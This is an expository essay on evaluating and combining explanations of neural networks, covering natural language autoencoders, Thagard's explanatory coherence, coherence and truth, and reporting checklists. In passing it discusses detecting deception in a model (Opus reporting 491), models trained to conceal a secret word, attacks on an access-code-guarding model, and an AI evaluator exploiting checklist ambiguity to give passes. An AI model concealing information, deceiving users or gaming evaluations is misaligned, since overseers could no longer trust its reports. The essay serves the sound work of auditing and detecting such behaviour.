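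The comparisons would also take a lot of computation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers Anthropic released write about 130 tokens per explanation. Sampling eight explanations for each of ten tokens would generate over 10,000 tokens and leave 2,880 pairs of explanations from different tokens to compare. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations, but their judge assessed each explanation separately.

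A reconstructor that reads all the explanations together could still benefit from contradictory wording, as it can within a single explanation. Repeating a fact would also waste space, so training might leave each fact in only one explanation, making the others harder to understand on their own.

Nobody appears to have published an NLA trained to make its explanations of different tokens agree. The closest work is by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, who gave NLAs for Qwen3-8B information from several tokens at once. They tried three approaches:

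- The verbalizer received a learned weighted average of earlier activations in addition to the current token's activations. This made explanations better at revealing when a book was written, with little effect on the other tests.
- It received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, but the reconstructor rebuilt only the last one. The explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens straight from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.
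- For a quarter of the training examples, the NLA described and rebuilt the average of 4 to 256 activations. One explanation then covered a whole stretch of text.

The third approach gives only one explanation for each stretch, so there is no disagreement within it, but averaging can hide information. When Qwen had made up a result, averaging over the result's tokens made the fabrication easier to detect. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer. None of these approaches compares one explanation with another.

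Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to score true accounts above similar false ones, and separately suggests a system that reads several activations along with the conversation. Combining the two might provide a signal for whether accounts are consistent with each other. This would require reliable examples of true and false accounts, which are hardest to get for claims about what a model intends.

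A reward for agreement could also make explanations vague, since explanations with little detail rarely contradict each other. Bazzani and Mossing saw explanations become vaguer when they rewarded factual accuracy throughout training. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event, probably at a university, without naming one. Using the reward only briefly at the end of training worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, though the explanations became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

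The more serious risk is a false explanation that stays consistent across tokens. When the verbalizer gives three different names for Jonn Hart, readers can tell that at least two are wrong, but they would have no such clue if it repeated the same wrong name at every token. Because the verbalizer could earn the reward by repeating one mistake, recurrence across tokens would become much weaker evidence of truth.

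Šekrst and Geld describe a similar problem with people's explanations of their own choices. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. They worded these explanations much like explanations for real choices. The researchers could tell them apart only because they had a separate record of the original choice.

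It may be better to leave the conflicts in and combine the explanations afterwards. To test whether explanations reveal facts such as a writer's native language, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge read explanations of several tokens together. The judge had to list conflicting claims separately, and the explanations received partial credit when their claims supported different answers. In a related test, Qwen3-8B usually predicted such facts more accurately from the explanations than from the original text.

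Models with a planted secret word would be a good test of a reward for agreement between explanations, because the researchers know the right answer. If training with this reward made the explanations agree more often without making them name the right word more often, it would only have made the mistakes more consistent.

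## Choosing the set of explanations that fits best: Thagard's model of explanatory coherence

When explanations conflict, a reader has to decide which claims to keep. Deciding one claim at a time is risky, because the case for each claim depends on which others the reader accepts. The philosopher Paul Thagard studied the same problem in the history of science, where rival theories explain overlapping evidence. In *Explanatory coherence* (1989), he proposed accepting the set of claims that fits together best, and he built a program called ECHO to find it. He tried ECHO on Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory, Darwin's argument for evolution against creationism, and legal cases.

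### Seven principles

Thagard's theory starts from pairs of propositions, which either cohere (hold together) or incohere (resist holding together). Mills and Gutierrez (2016), in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, a student summary, list the original principles:

1. Symmetry: if one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
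3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere.
4. Data priority: descriptions of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Acceptability: whether to accept a proposition depends on its coherence with all the others, and a hypothesis that explains only some of the relevant evidence is weak.
7. System coherence: the coherence of the whole set depends on the coherence of its pairs.

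In *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, Thagard (1997) revises the list of principles, replacing system coherence with a new principle called competition. Under this principle, two hypotheses that explain the same thing compete unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together. For example, a meteorite impact and a fall in sea level could both have happened, but scientists generally treat them as competing explanations of why the dinosaurs died out.

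This default is less safe for neural networks, where one output often has several causes. When a message contains both "free" and "prize", either word is enough to make the OR filter flag it, so accepting one word as a cause is no reason to reject the other.

### How ECHO reaches a verdict

ECHO represents each proposition as a unit in a small network. The user enters which hypotheses explain which evidence and which propositions contradict each other. ECHO then places an excitatory (positively weighted) link between propositions that cohere and an inhibitory (negatively weighted) link between those that incohere. A special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, has an excitatory link to every observation.

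Activation spreads from the evidence unit to the observations, then to the hypotheses that explain them. Rival hypotheses push each other's activation down. At each step, ECHO adds up the input to unit $j$ from the units linked to it, $\text{net}_j = \sum_i w_{ij}a_i$, and updates the unit's activation:

$$a_j \leftarrow (1-d)\,a_j + \begin{cases} \text{net}_j\,(1 - a_j) & \text{if } \text{net}_j > 0 \\ \text{net}_j\,(a_j + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

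Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a link and $d$ is a decay rate. Activations stay between −1 and 1. Once they stop changing, ECHO typically accepts the propositions with activations above 0 and rejects the rest. ECHO gives observations an initial advantage but can still reject one that fits badly with everything else.

Thagard set the default weights at 0.04 for excitatory links and −0.06 for inhibitory ones, with a decay rate of 0.05, after experiments in which networks with these values tended to settle quickly. Larger networks didn't need more steps to settle than small ones.

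### Satisfying the greatest weight of constraints

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, restate the problem without the network. If two propositions cohere, they have a positive constraint between them, which you satisfy by accepting both or rejecting both. If they incohere, they have a negative constraint, which you satisfy by accepting one and rejecting the other. Every constraint has a weight, and the most coherent choice of which propositions to accept and which to reject satisfies the greatest total weight.

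This invented example is loosely based on the case in which Opus reported 491 after a tool returned 492. Hypothesis A is that Opus reused its earlier answer, and hypothesis B is that it planned to deceive the user. The two observations are the report of 491 and a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before Opus called the tool. A explains both observations, but B explains only the report. Each explanatory link has a weight of 1, and both observations are accepted from the start.

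| Hypotheses accepted | Score if the conflict between A and B weighs 2 | Score if it weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 3 |
| B alone | 3 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

With a conflict weight of 2, accepting A alone scores highest, because it satisfies the conflict and every link except B's. With a weight of 1, accepting A alone ties with accepting both, and with any lower weight, accepting both scores highest.

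ECHO is just as sensitive to its weights. With the default weights, A settles at about 0.51 and B, the deception explanation, at about −0.17, so ECHO rejects B. If you halve the inhibitory weight to −0.03, A settles at 0.44 and B at 0.16, and ECHO accepts both.

The conclusion about deception therefore depends on how strongly the two hypotheses exclude each other, which the program doesn't calculate. A model could reuse an earlier answer and also intend to hide the discrepancy, so someone has to judge how plausible that combination is before running the program.

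Giving priority to the observations matters even more than the conflict weight. Accepting B and rejecting A and both observations also scores 4, because A and the observations are still on the same side and B is on the other. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes the score, since each constraint depends only on whether two propositions are on the same side. Without data priority, the procedure can't distinguish accepting a theory that fits all the evidence from rejecting both the theory and the evidence. Linking each observation to something that is always accepted, with a weight of 1, raises the score for accepting A and the observations and rejecting B to 6, while the reverse stays at 4.

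### Why large problems need approximations

With $n$ propositions there are $2^n$ ways to accept and reject them, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 propositions. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case exactly would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof starts from MAX CUT, the known hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

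The simplest shortcut is to accept or reject propositions one at a time and never revise a decision. In the example with a conflict weight of 2, if B comes first, the method accepts it because that satisfies B's link to the first observation. Accepting A would then satisfy two explanatory links, and rejecting A would satisfy the conflict, so each choice adds 2. The method rejects a proposition when there is a tie, so it ends with B alone, which isn't the best answer. A researcher who settles on one explanation before looking at the next runs the same risk.

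The other three methods can revise earlier choices. One uses a network like ECHO's. Another starts from a random division and keeps moving whichever proposition improves the score most. The third, semidefinite programming, guarantees a solution with at least 87.8% of the best possible weight. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's tests, all three gave the same results except when there were ties.

A score of 87.8% means that you reached 87.8% of the best possible total, not that 87.8% of the decisions are right. Ten separate copies of the example have a best total of 40. If you wrongly choose B over A in four of them, you still score 36, or 90%.

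The method also considers explanations only in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three. For example, "the user speaks only one language", "the user speaks Russian" and "the user speaks Korean" can't all be true, but any two of them can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that Thagard knows of ways to convert such cases into pairs, so this is more of an inconvenience than a fundamental limit.

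### Is the most coherent set likely to be true?

The set of explanations that fits best can still be false. An old objection to coherence theories is that for any coherent system there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The small XOR network had this problem, since several interpretations of its neurons were each consistent and reproduced everything the network did.

In 1994, the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes their conclusion that a more coherent set of beliefs is "often less likely to be true" than the less coherent set it grew from. For example, suppose Jane tells you that Tweety is a bird and Carl tells you that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly. Then Rick tells you that Tweety is a penguin, and all three fit together well. But the three claims can't be more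 likely to all be true than the first two, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this comparison ignores the evidence from the reports themselves. Suppose that after hearing Jane and Carl, you think there is a 10% chance that both are right and a 5% chance that Tweety is a penguin. If Rick is 80 times as likely to say "penguin" when it is true as when it is false, his report raises the chance that Tweety is a penguin to 81%. The chance that all three claims are true is then also 81%, whereas the chance that the first two were true was only 10% before he spoke. Adding a claim can therefore make the whole set more credible, but only if something independent supports the new claim. An interpretability researcher who invents a hypothesis to reconcile two explanations has no such support for it, so Klein and Warfield's objection applies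 in full.

Later results are harder for coherence theories to answer. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent, each is somewhat reliable, and other conditions are equal. A measure of coherence here is any number calculated from the probabilities of the claims themselves.

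Bovens and Hartmann's argument relies on pairs of sets whose ranking reverses as the sources become more reliable. For example, one set of three claims has a 10% chance that all three are true and a 90% chance that exactly one is. A second set of three claims has a 10% chance that all three are true, a 15% chance that exactly two are, and a 75% chance that none is. A separate source reports each claim.

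| How much likelier a source is to report a claim if it is true | Chance that all of the first set is true | Chance that all of the second set is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 92% | 86% |
| twice | 31% | 37% |

A measure of coherence has to give each set one score, whether the sources are weak or strong. Ranking the first set higher is wrong when the sources are weak, and ranking the second higher is wrong when they are strong.

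These results rule out a guarantee, but coherence can still be useful evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also more probable. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) suggests several ways for coherence theorists to resist the theorems. Incoherence is also informative, since two claims that contradict each other can't both be true.

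### Thagard's replies

Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, rejects the whole attempt to connect coherence with truth through probability. He gives three reasons:

- Interpretation: a probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. Scientific theories don't have frequencies, and degrees of belief needn't match the truth.
- Realization: philosophers have failed to define coherence in a way that makes the connection work.
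- Implementation: realistic cases need large numbers of conditional probabilities that nobody has.

The first reason is weaker for explanations of neural networks than for scientific theories. Nobody can count how often theories like evolution are true, but you can run a verbalizer on thousands of texts and count how often its claims about them are true. With the second reason, Thagard partly concedes the point, because the impossibility theorems also imply that the connection between coherence and probability fails. He blames probability for this, while Olsson blames coherence.

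Thagard's positive argument relies on the favoured status that explanatory coherence gives to observations. Thagard and Verbeurgt call this kind of coherence problem discriminating because it favours some propositions, without guaranteeing their acceptance, whereas a pure coherence problem treats all propositions equally at the start. If the world causes our observations, hypotheses that fit them have some connection with the world. This answers the worry that a coherent system might have no connection with reality, but two rival theories could still fit the same observations.

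Thagard accepts that highly coherent theories have often been false. The phlogiston theory, for example, explained fire, rusting and breathing by a substance that was supposed to escape from things as they burn. He therefore also requires a theory to broaden and deepen. A theory broadens when it explains new facts, and deepens when a more basic mechanism, supported by its own evidence, explains why it works. The germ theory of disease deepened when biologists discovered how viruses infect cells and copy themselves. Nobody found a mechanism underlying phlogiston. Thagard concludes that a coherent theory that has both broadened and deepened is probably at least approximately true. He knows of no such theory that turned out to be mostly false, but allows that there could be one.

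For a neural network, broadening means testing an explanation on new prompts. Deepening could mean finding the features and connections that produce the behaviour, as the attribution graph did for Opus's answer of 491. The history of science only loosely supports applying this rule to networks, but the rule has a practical advantage: rewording the explanations cannot satisfy it, because both requirements call for evidence from outside the original set.

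### When one verbalizer supplies all the witnesses

Philosophers often compare coherent beliefs with witnesses who tell the same story. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that individually unreliable witnesses can be convincing together, because they would be unlikely to invent the same false story. The argument requires the witnesses to be independent and each to have some credibility. If each witness is as likely to report something when it is false as when it is true, agreement among even a hundred independent witnesses is no evidence that it is true.

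Suppose you think that a claim about a model has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three explanations then make the claim, and each is three times as likely to do so if the claim is true. If they are independent, each one triples the odds:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 6.75$$

Odds of 6.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.87. But if the second and third explanations are copies of the first, the odds triple only once, to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 0.43. Three explanations that agree can therefore make a claim very likely or leave it more likely false than true, depending on how independent they are.

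Even occasional copying greatly weakens the evidence that agreement between explanations provides. In the next table, an explanation has a 60% chance of containing the claim if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The second and third explanations are either both copied from the first or both independent.

| Chance that the explanations are copies | Probability that the claim is true |
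|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.43 |

Independent explanations would all make the same false claim 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for copied explanations, so a small chance of copying accounts for most of the false agreement.

Explanations of neighbouring tokens are between these extremes, because one verbalizer writes them all from activations in the same context. If a prompt looks artificial, the verbalizer might mention a test at ten tokens in a row even if the model has no representation of being tested. Shared information weakens the evidence only if it makes the explanations prone to the same mistakes. Ten explanations might also mention a test because the model does represent one throughout the passage.

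You don't need to assume independence if you can measure the whole pattern. Using passages or models for which you know the answer, such as models with a planted secret, you can count how often three neighbouring explanations make a claim of the same kind when it is true and when it is false. If they do so in 40% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, their agreement multiplies the odds by 4, not by 27, and the claim's probability rises from 20% to 50%.

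Checking an explanation with a second method, such as an attribution graph, is usually more informative than having the verbalizer explain a fourth token, because the graph doesn't share the verbalizer's quirks, though it can share the target model's.

### Searching for a coherent set in practice

*Evaluating Explanations* provides some of the criteria for such a search, though not the search itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat consistency as a requirement, so a single contradiction disqualifies an explanation. Thagard's constraints are softer, because you can accept two conflicting claims if the rest of the evidence outweighs the cost. They also define co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation $E$ connects observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

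$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation gives Opus a 50% chance of reusing its earlier answer on each of two problems, but predicts that it will do the same thing on both. If Opus reuses its answer both times, the explanation gave that result a probability of 0.5. Treating the problems separately would have given 0.25, so co-explanation is $\log 2$. Co-explanation needs a separate check on accuracy, because an explanation can connect two observations strongly while making both very unlikely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current interpretability methods often neglect co-explanation.

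A search would begin with candidate explanations, including rivals that the verbalizer didn't write. The observation to explain is that the verbalizer wrote "deceptive". One hypothesis is that Opus intended to deceive, and another is that the verbalizer tends to write "deceptive" whenever two numbers disagree. If you enter Opus's intent to deceive as an observation instead of a hypothesis, data priority gives the verbalizer's mistakes an unwarranted advantage. The list of candidates also needs to be broad, because the procedure can only choose from what you give it. In the example, accepting neither hypothesis scores 0, so a poor explanation will win if it has no rivals.

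The search would also need a way to detect contradictions. Fifty explanations with nine claims each contain 450 claims, or 101,025 pairs. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would create about a thousand false conflicts. The detector also shouldn't flag apparent contradictions that accurately describe the model's state, like "odd" and "even" in the random-number test. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, makes the similar point that an explanation can be consistent even when it describes a conflict between a model's output and some of its input.

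The explanatory links need testing too. Mills and Gutierrez criticise ECHO because its programmer decides what explains what, and can influence the result. Researchers can check these decisions by experimenting on a network, which they can't do with a historical case. If Opus reports 491 because it reused its earlier answer, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 91 before the tool call should make that report less common. If suppressing the feature has no effect, and other features aren't compensating, researchers should remove the link between hypothesis A and the report of 491. With a conflict weight of 2, A alone and B alone would then both score 3.

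When the scores are this close, it is better to keep several sets than to pick one. Nicholas Rescher proposed finding every maximal consistent subset, meaning a set of compatible claims to which you can't add any other claim without a contradiction. If A and B exclude each other, there are two such subsets, each containing both observations and one of the two explanations. Rescher then chose the most plausible subset, but a researcher could report both, along with an experiment that would distinguish them. Claims that appear in every high-scoring set are safer to rely on. Laberge and colleagues similarly kept the orderings that all their good models shared. Repeating the search with different conflict weights would also help. In the original example, A is in the best set at every weight, while B drops out once the weight rises above 1, so only the conclusion about deception depends on the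 weight.

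## What a report of attributions should state

You can only judge whether explanations fit together if you know what each one measures. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that any study using additive scores should state.

| What to state | Mistake it prevents | Support in their paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model and the exact output | Comparing scores for a probability with scores for log odds | Earlier methods that explain different outputs |
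| 2. What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | Comparing tokens with whole phrases, or losing the signs | Methods that score different units |
| 3. The reference | Not knowing what the input is being compared with | A study in which a new reference could reverse the signs of most scores |
| 4. How the method removes features | Confusing what a model uses with what predicts its output | A theorem that two kinds of Shapley value can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated |
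| 5. The path or sampling design | Blaming the model for a difference between methods | Some paths lose the guarantee of equal scores for interchangeable features |
| 6. Which mathematical conditions hold | Assuming a guarantee, such as completeness, that the method lacks | A table of nine conditions for 27 methods |
| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | Mistaking noise for importance | Studies of error in sampled Shapley values |
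| 8. The result of a randomization check | Trusting scores that hardly depend on what the model learned | Experiments in which some image methods failed the check |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Trusting scores that predict the model's behaviour badly | Published metrics, with their known weaknesses |
| 10. Known failure modes that apply | Reading a score as the effect of changing a feature | Documented failures, including a model trained to hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP |

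The choice of output can determine whether two features interact. Suppose a spam filter's log odds are 0 for an email with neither "free" nor "prize", 2 with one of these words and 4 with both. The interaction in log odds is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The same outputs as probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. Two researchers could therefore correctly disagree about whether the words interact if one used log odds and the other used probabilities.

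Sarpong and Commey support the checklist with earlier research and two filled-in examples. They don't test whether it improves reports, and they call it a proposal, not an accepted standard.

The randomization check replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, or retrains the model on shuffled labels, to see whether the attribution scores change. Sarpong and Commey's summary of published results includes no results of this check for SHAP or LIME, so people using these popular methods would have to run it themselves.

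The item on faithfulness is also too easy to satisfy. Faithfulness metrics often disagree, so a researcher could try several and report only the most favourable. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting the disagreements, which would be a better rule for the checklist.

### Labels and written explanations

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers only additive scores for input features. It leaves out labels for internal features and written explanations of activations. Some items are still useful beyond input scores. For example, labels should be tested with a randomization check, because the labels from Gerasimov and colleagues' random-weight GPT-2 could score well.

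Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a separate set of disclosures for claims about a network's internal mechanisms. Researchers should say whether a claim is causal, how they establish the cause and what they assume. They should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For instance, if restoring one component's activity restores a behaviour, researchers can credit that component only if the change didn't activate another route to the same behaviour.

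Lin and Liu looked at ten interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also found no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, but the people coding those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one.

### How selection makes a set look coherent

A researcher could follow both proposals and still publish the best of 50 attempts, because neither requires reporting how many explanations the researcher produced. Suppose a verbalizer wrongly mentions deception at 2% of tokens. A transcript of 1,000 tokens will have about 20 such explanations, so a researcher could show eight that all mention deception.

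*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies how providers select among explanations that describe how an input would have to change to reverse a decision. Its definition assumes that the provider has fixed the models, the methods and a way of ranking the results in advance. An explanation is then cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one.

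In one example, a model denies a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision is earning €3,000 more and being a man. A bank that wants to hide the role of gender could instead show her a set of three changes that would also reverse it, which are earning €1,000 more, having a permanent job and being a year older.

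If the bank had promised the explanation with the fewest changes, its choice is cherry-picking. But it could claim afterwards that it ranks explanations by their distance from the original application. With the features rescaled, the explanation without gender has a distance of 1.025 and the one with gender has 1.044, so the bank's choice comes first under a reasonable rule.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect this on census data. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the random seeds and ten candidate explanations for each person. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the auditor could see that some explanations weren't the best available. When the provider claimed to rank by the number of changes, the auditor found no mismatches in the first ten people but eight in the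 first 100. At that rate, an audit of ten people would miss the practice 43% of the time, and the auditor would need to check 36 people for a 95% chance of catching it.

Detection is even harder without fixed seeds. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs that Hinns and colleagues compared, the run that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted run. The search stops at the first change that works, so the result depends heavily on chance. An exact rerun can show that the declared procedure can produce the explanation, but it can't rule out that the provider also tried something else. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the seeds in advance and agreeing on standards for each field.

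An analyst can also be selective in choosing the model. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how an analyst can combine individually defensible choices, such as the type of model and the treatment of missing data, until the SHAP scores support the conclusion they want. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure how vulnerable a group of similarly accurate models is to this. They find the feature that ranks among the top $k$ in the largest share of the models, then subtract that share from 1.

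A score of 0 doesn't rule out manipulation, contrary to what Woźnica and colleagues say. Income could be in the top three for every model while sex is in the top three for only half of them. The score would be 0, and an analyst could still pick a model whose top three leave out sex. It would be safer to report, for every feature that matters to the decision, the share of models that have it in their top three.

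### Choosing which tokens to explain

Selection can mislead even when it has a good purpose. Explaining every token in a transcript takes a lot of computation, so Torrielli and colleagues looked for the tokens most likely to reveal a threat, such as a hidden instruction, a lie or a concealed word. They used a language model to label whether each NLA explanation was about the threat. On three of the four datasets, about 1% to 30% of the explanations were about it.

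The best method generally used only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token was in the user's message or the model's reply. When this method chose eight tokens per transcript on those three datasets, 49% of the explanations were relevant, compared with 19% for tokens chosen at random. A reader would see about four relevant explanations instead of one or two from the same transcript. Choosing tokens this way helps find a threat, but it exaggerates how often the explanations mention one.

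A relevant explanation can also be wrong about whether there is a threat. In the fourth dataset, people attack a model that is supposed to protect an access code. The judge marked 68% to 86% of the explanations as relevant, partly because a model obeying its original instructions could also meet the judge's criteria. Relevant explanations were less common when the attack succeeded. Eight unanimous explanations from this dataset would be very weak evidence of whether an attack had worked.

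### What to add for a set of explanations

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing on random or complete samples and reporting negative cases. For a set of explanations, I would make this more specific with six additions to the checklist:

- **Numbers:** how many explanations you produced and how many you show, including discarded runs and models.
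- **Selection rule:** how you chose them, and whether you fixed the rule before seeing the results. For an NLA, this includes the layer, the tokens and the number of samples per token.
- **Contradictions:** every conflict you know of, including any that may accurately describe an undecided model.
- **Joint test:** whether you tested the explanations together, and what happened.
- **Unexplained share:** how much of the behaviour is left over, and what it is a share of. The variance that an NLA misses isn't comparable with the influence that an attribution graph can't trace.
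- **Independent agreement:** which claims have support from methods that don't share the same sources of error, and not only from more texts by one verbalizer.

### One report, written twice

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan whenever its log odds of refusal are above 0. In this invented case, an analyst explains one refusal with four claims:

- The late payments were the most important reason.
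- Without them, the model would have approved the loan.
- The postcode played no part.
- The model thought the applicant was dishonest.

The analyst had deleted three phrases one at a time, which gave scores of 1.0 for the late payments, 0.5 for a short time in the job and 0 for the postcode. The claim about approval was a guess based on the late payments coming first. The claim about dishonesty came from three NLA explanations.

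A fuller set of tests gives these results:

| Phrases deleted | Log odds of refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | refuse |
| late payments | 1.0 | refuse |
| postcode | 2.0 | refuse |
| short time in job | 1.5 | refuse |
| late payments and postcode | −0.5 | approve |
| all three | −1.0 | approve |

The rewritten report adds the missing facts:

- **Numbers:** the analyst tested three of the application's 12 phrases and showed three of 400 written explanations.
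- **Selection rule:** the analyst chose the phrases by hand, and chose the explanations because they mentioned dishonesty.
- **Contradictions:** 12 explanations called the applicant dishonest, while 15 called the applicant open about past problems.
- **Joint test:** deleting the late payments and the postcode together reversed the decision, but deleting either alone didn't.
- **Unexplained share:** deleting all three phrases lowered the log odds by 3.0, but the separate scores add up to only 1.5, so they miss half of the joint effect.
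- **Independent agreement:** suppressing an internal feature labelled "missed payments" also made refusal less likely. No other method supported the claim about dishonesty, and the verbalizer mentioned dishonesty just as often for approved applicants.

| Original claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The late payments mattered most | Yes, among the three phrases tested |
| Without them, the model would have approved the loan | No, it would still have refused |
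| The postcode played no part | No, it was enough for a refusal without the late payments |
| The model thought the applicant was dishonest | No, the evidence doesn't support it |

Shapley values for the three phrases would be 1.75 for the late payments, 0.75 for the postcode and 0.5 for the short time in the job. They would show that the postcode mattered, but not that it could replace the late payments as a reason for refusal.

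### Is the extra detail worth it?

Fuller reports often take little extra time. Sarpong and Commey fill in their whole checklist for a credit model in one paragraph. Counts, selection rules and known contradictions are also quick to report if the researcher kept a record. Joint tests can take longer. Deleting every possible pair from a set of 12 phrases, for example, takes 66 runs, one for each pair.

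A more serious worry is that the detail will confuse readers. Neither Sarpong and Commey nor Hinns and colleagues tested this. But an applicant doesn't need to read every test. The bank could tell the applicant, "Either your late payments or your postcode was enough for a refusal," and give the full report to an auditor. That sentence is shorter and more accurate than the original four claims.

Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can also create false confidence. They suggest keeping requirements to a minimum and not treating them as proof of quality. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an AI agent that used a checklist to evaluate interpretability research tended to exploit ambiguity in the items to give a pass, though majority votes over repeated runs still agreed with human evaluators 89.4% of the time. Asking for counts and test results leaves less ambiguity to exploit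 than asking whether the selection was "fair".

For exploratory work, the most important additions are the numbers, the selection rule and the contradictions. Researchers can look for striking examples as long as readers don't mistake them for typical ones. Contradictions often suggest what to test next. Researchers can leave joint tests until they have a hypothesis worth testing.

When a report explains a decision about a person, the most important things to state are the exact model, output and reference, and the results of joint tests of any features the person could change or the decision-maker shouldn't use. The provider should also fix the selection rule in advance, because the provider may have a reason to hide an embarrassing explanation.

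For a decision about a model, such as whether to release it, independent agreement and the unexplained share matter more. Reviewers also need to know how often the same method raises false alarms on ordinary cases, and how much of each transcript nobody examined. Torrielli and colleagues tested reading only 5% of the tokens, chosen using chat structure. On three datasets, they found a relevant explanation in at least 95.8% as many transcripts as when they read every token. On the dataset about lying, the figure was only 81.3%, so an analysis that found no sign of deception could have missed it because it covered too few tokens.
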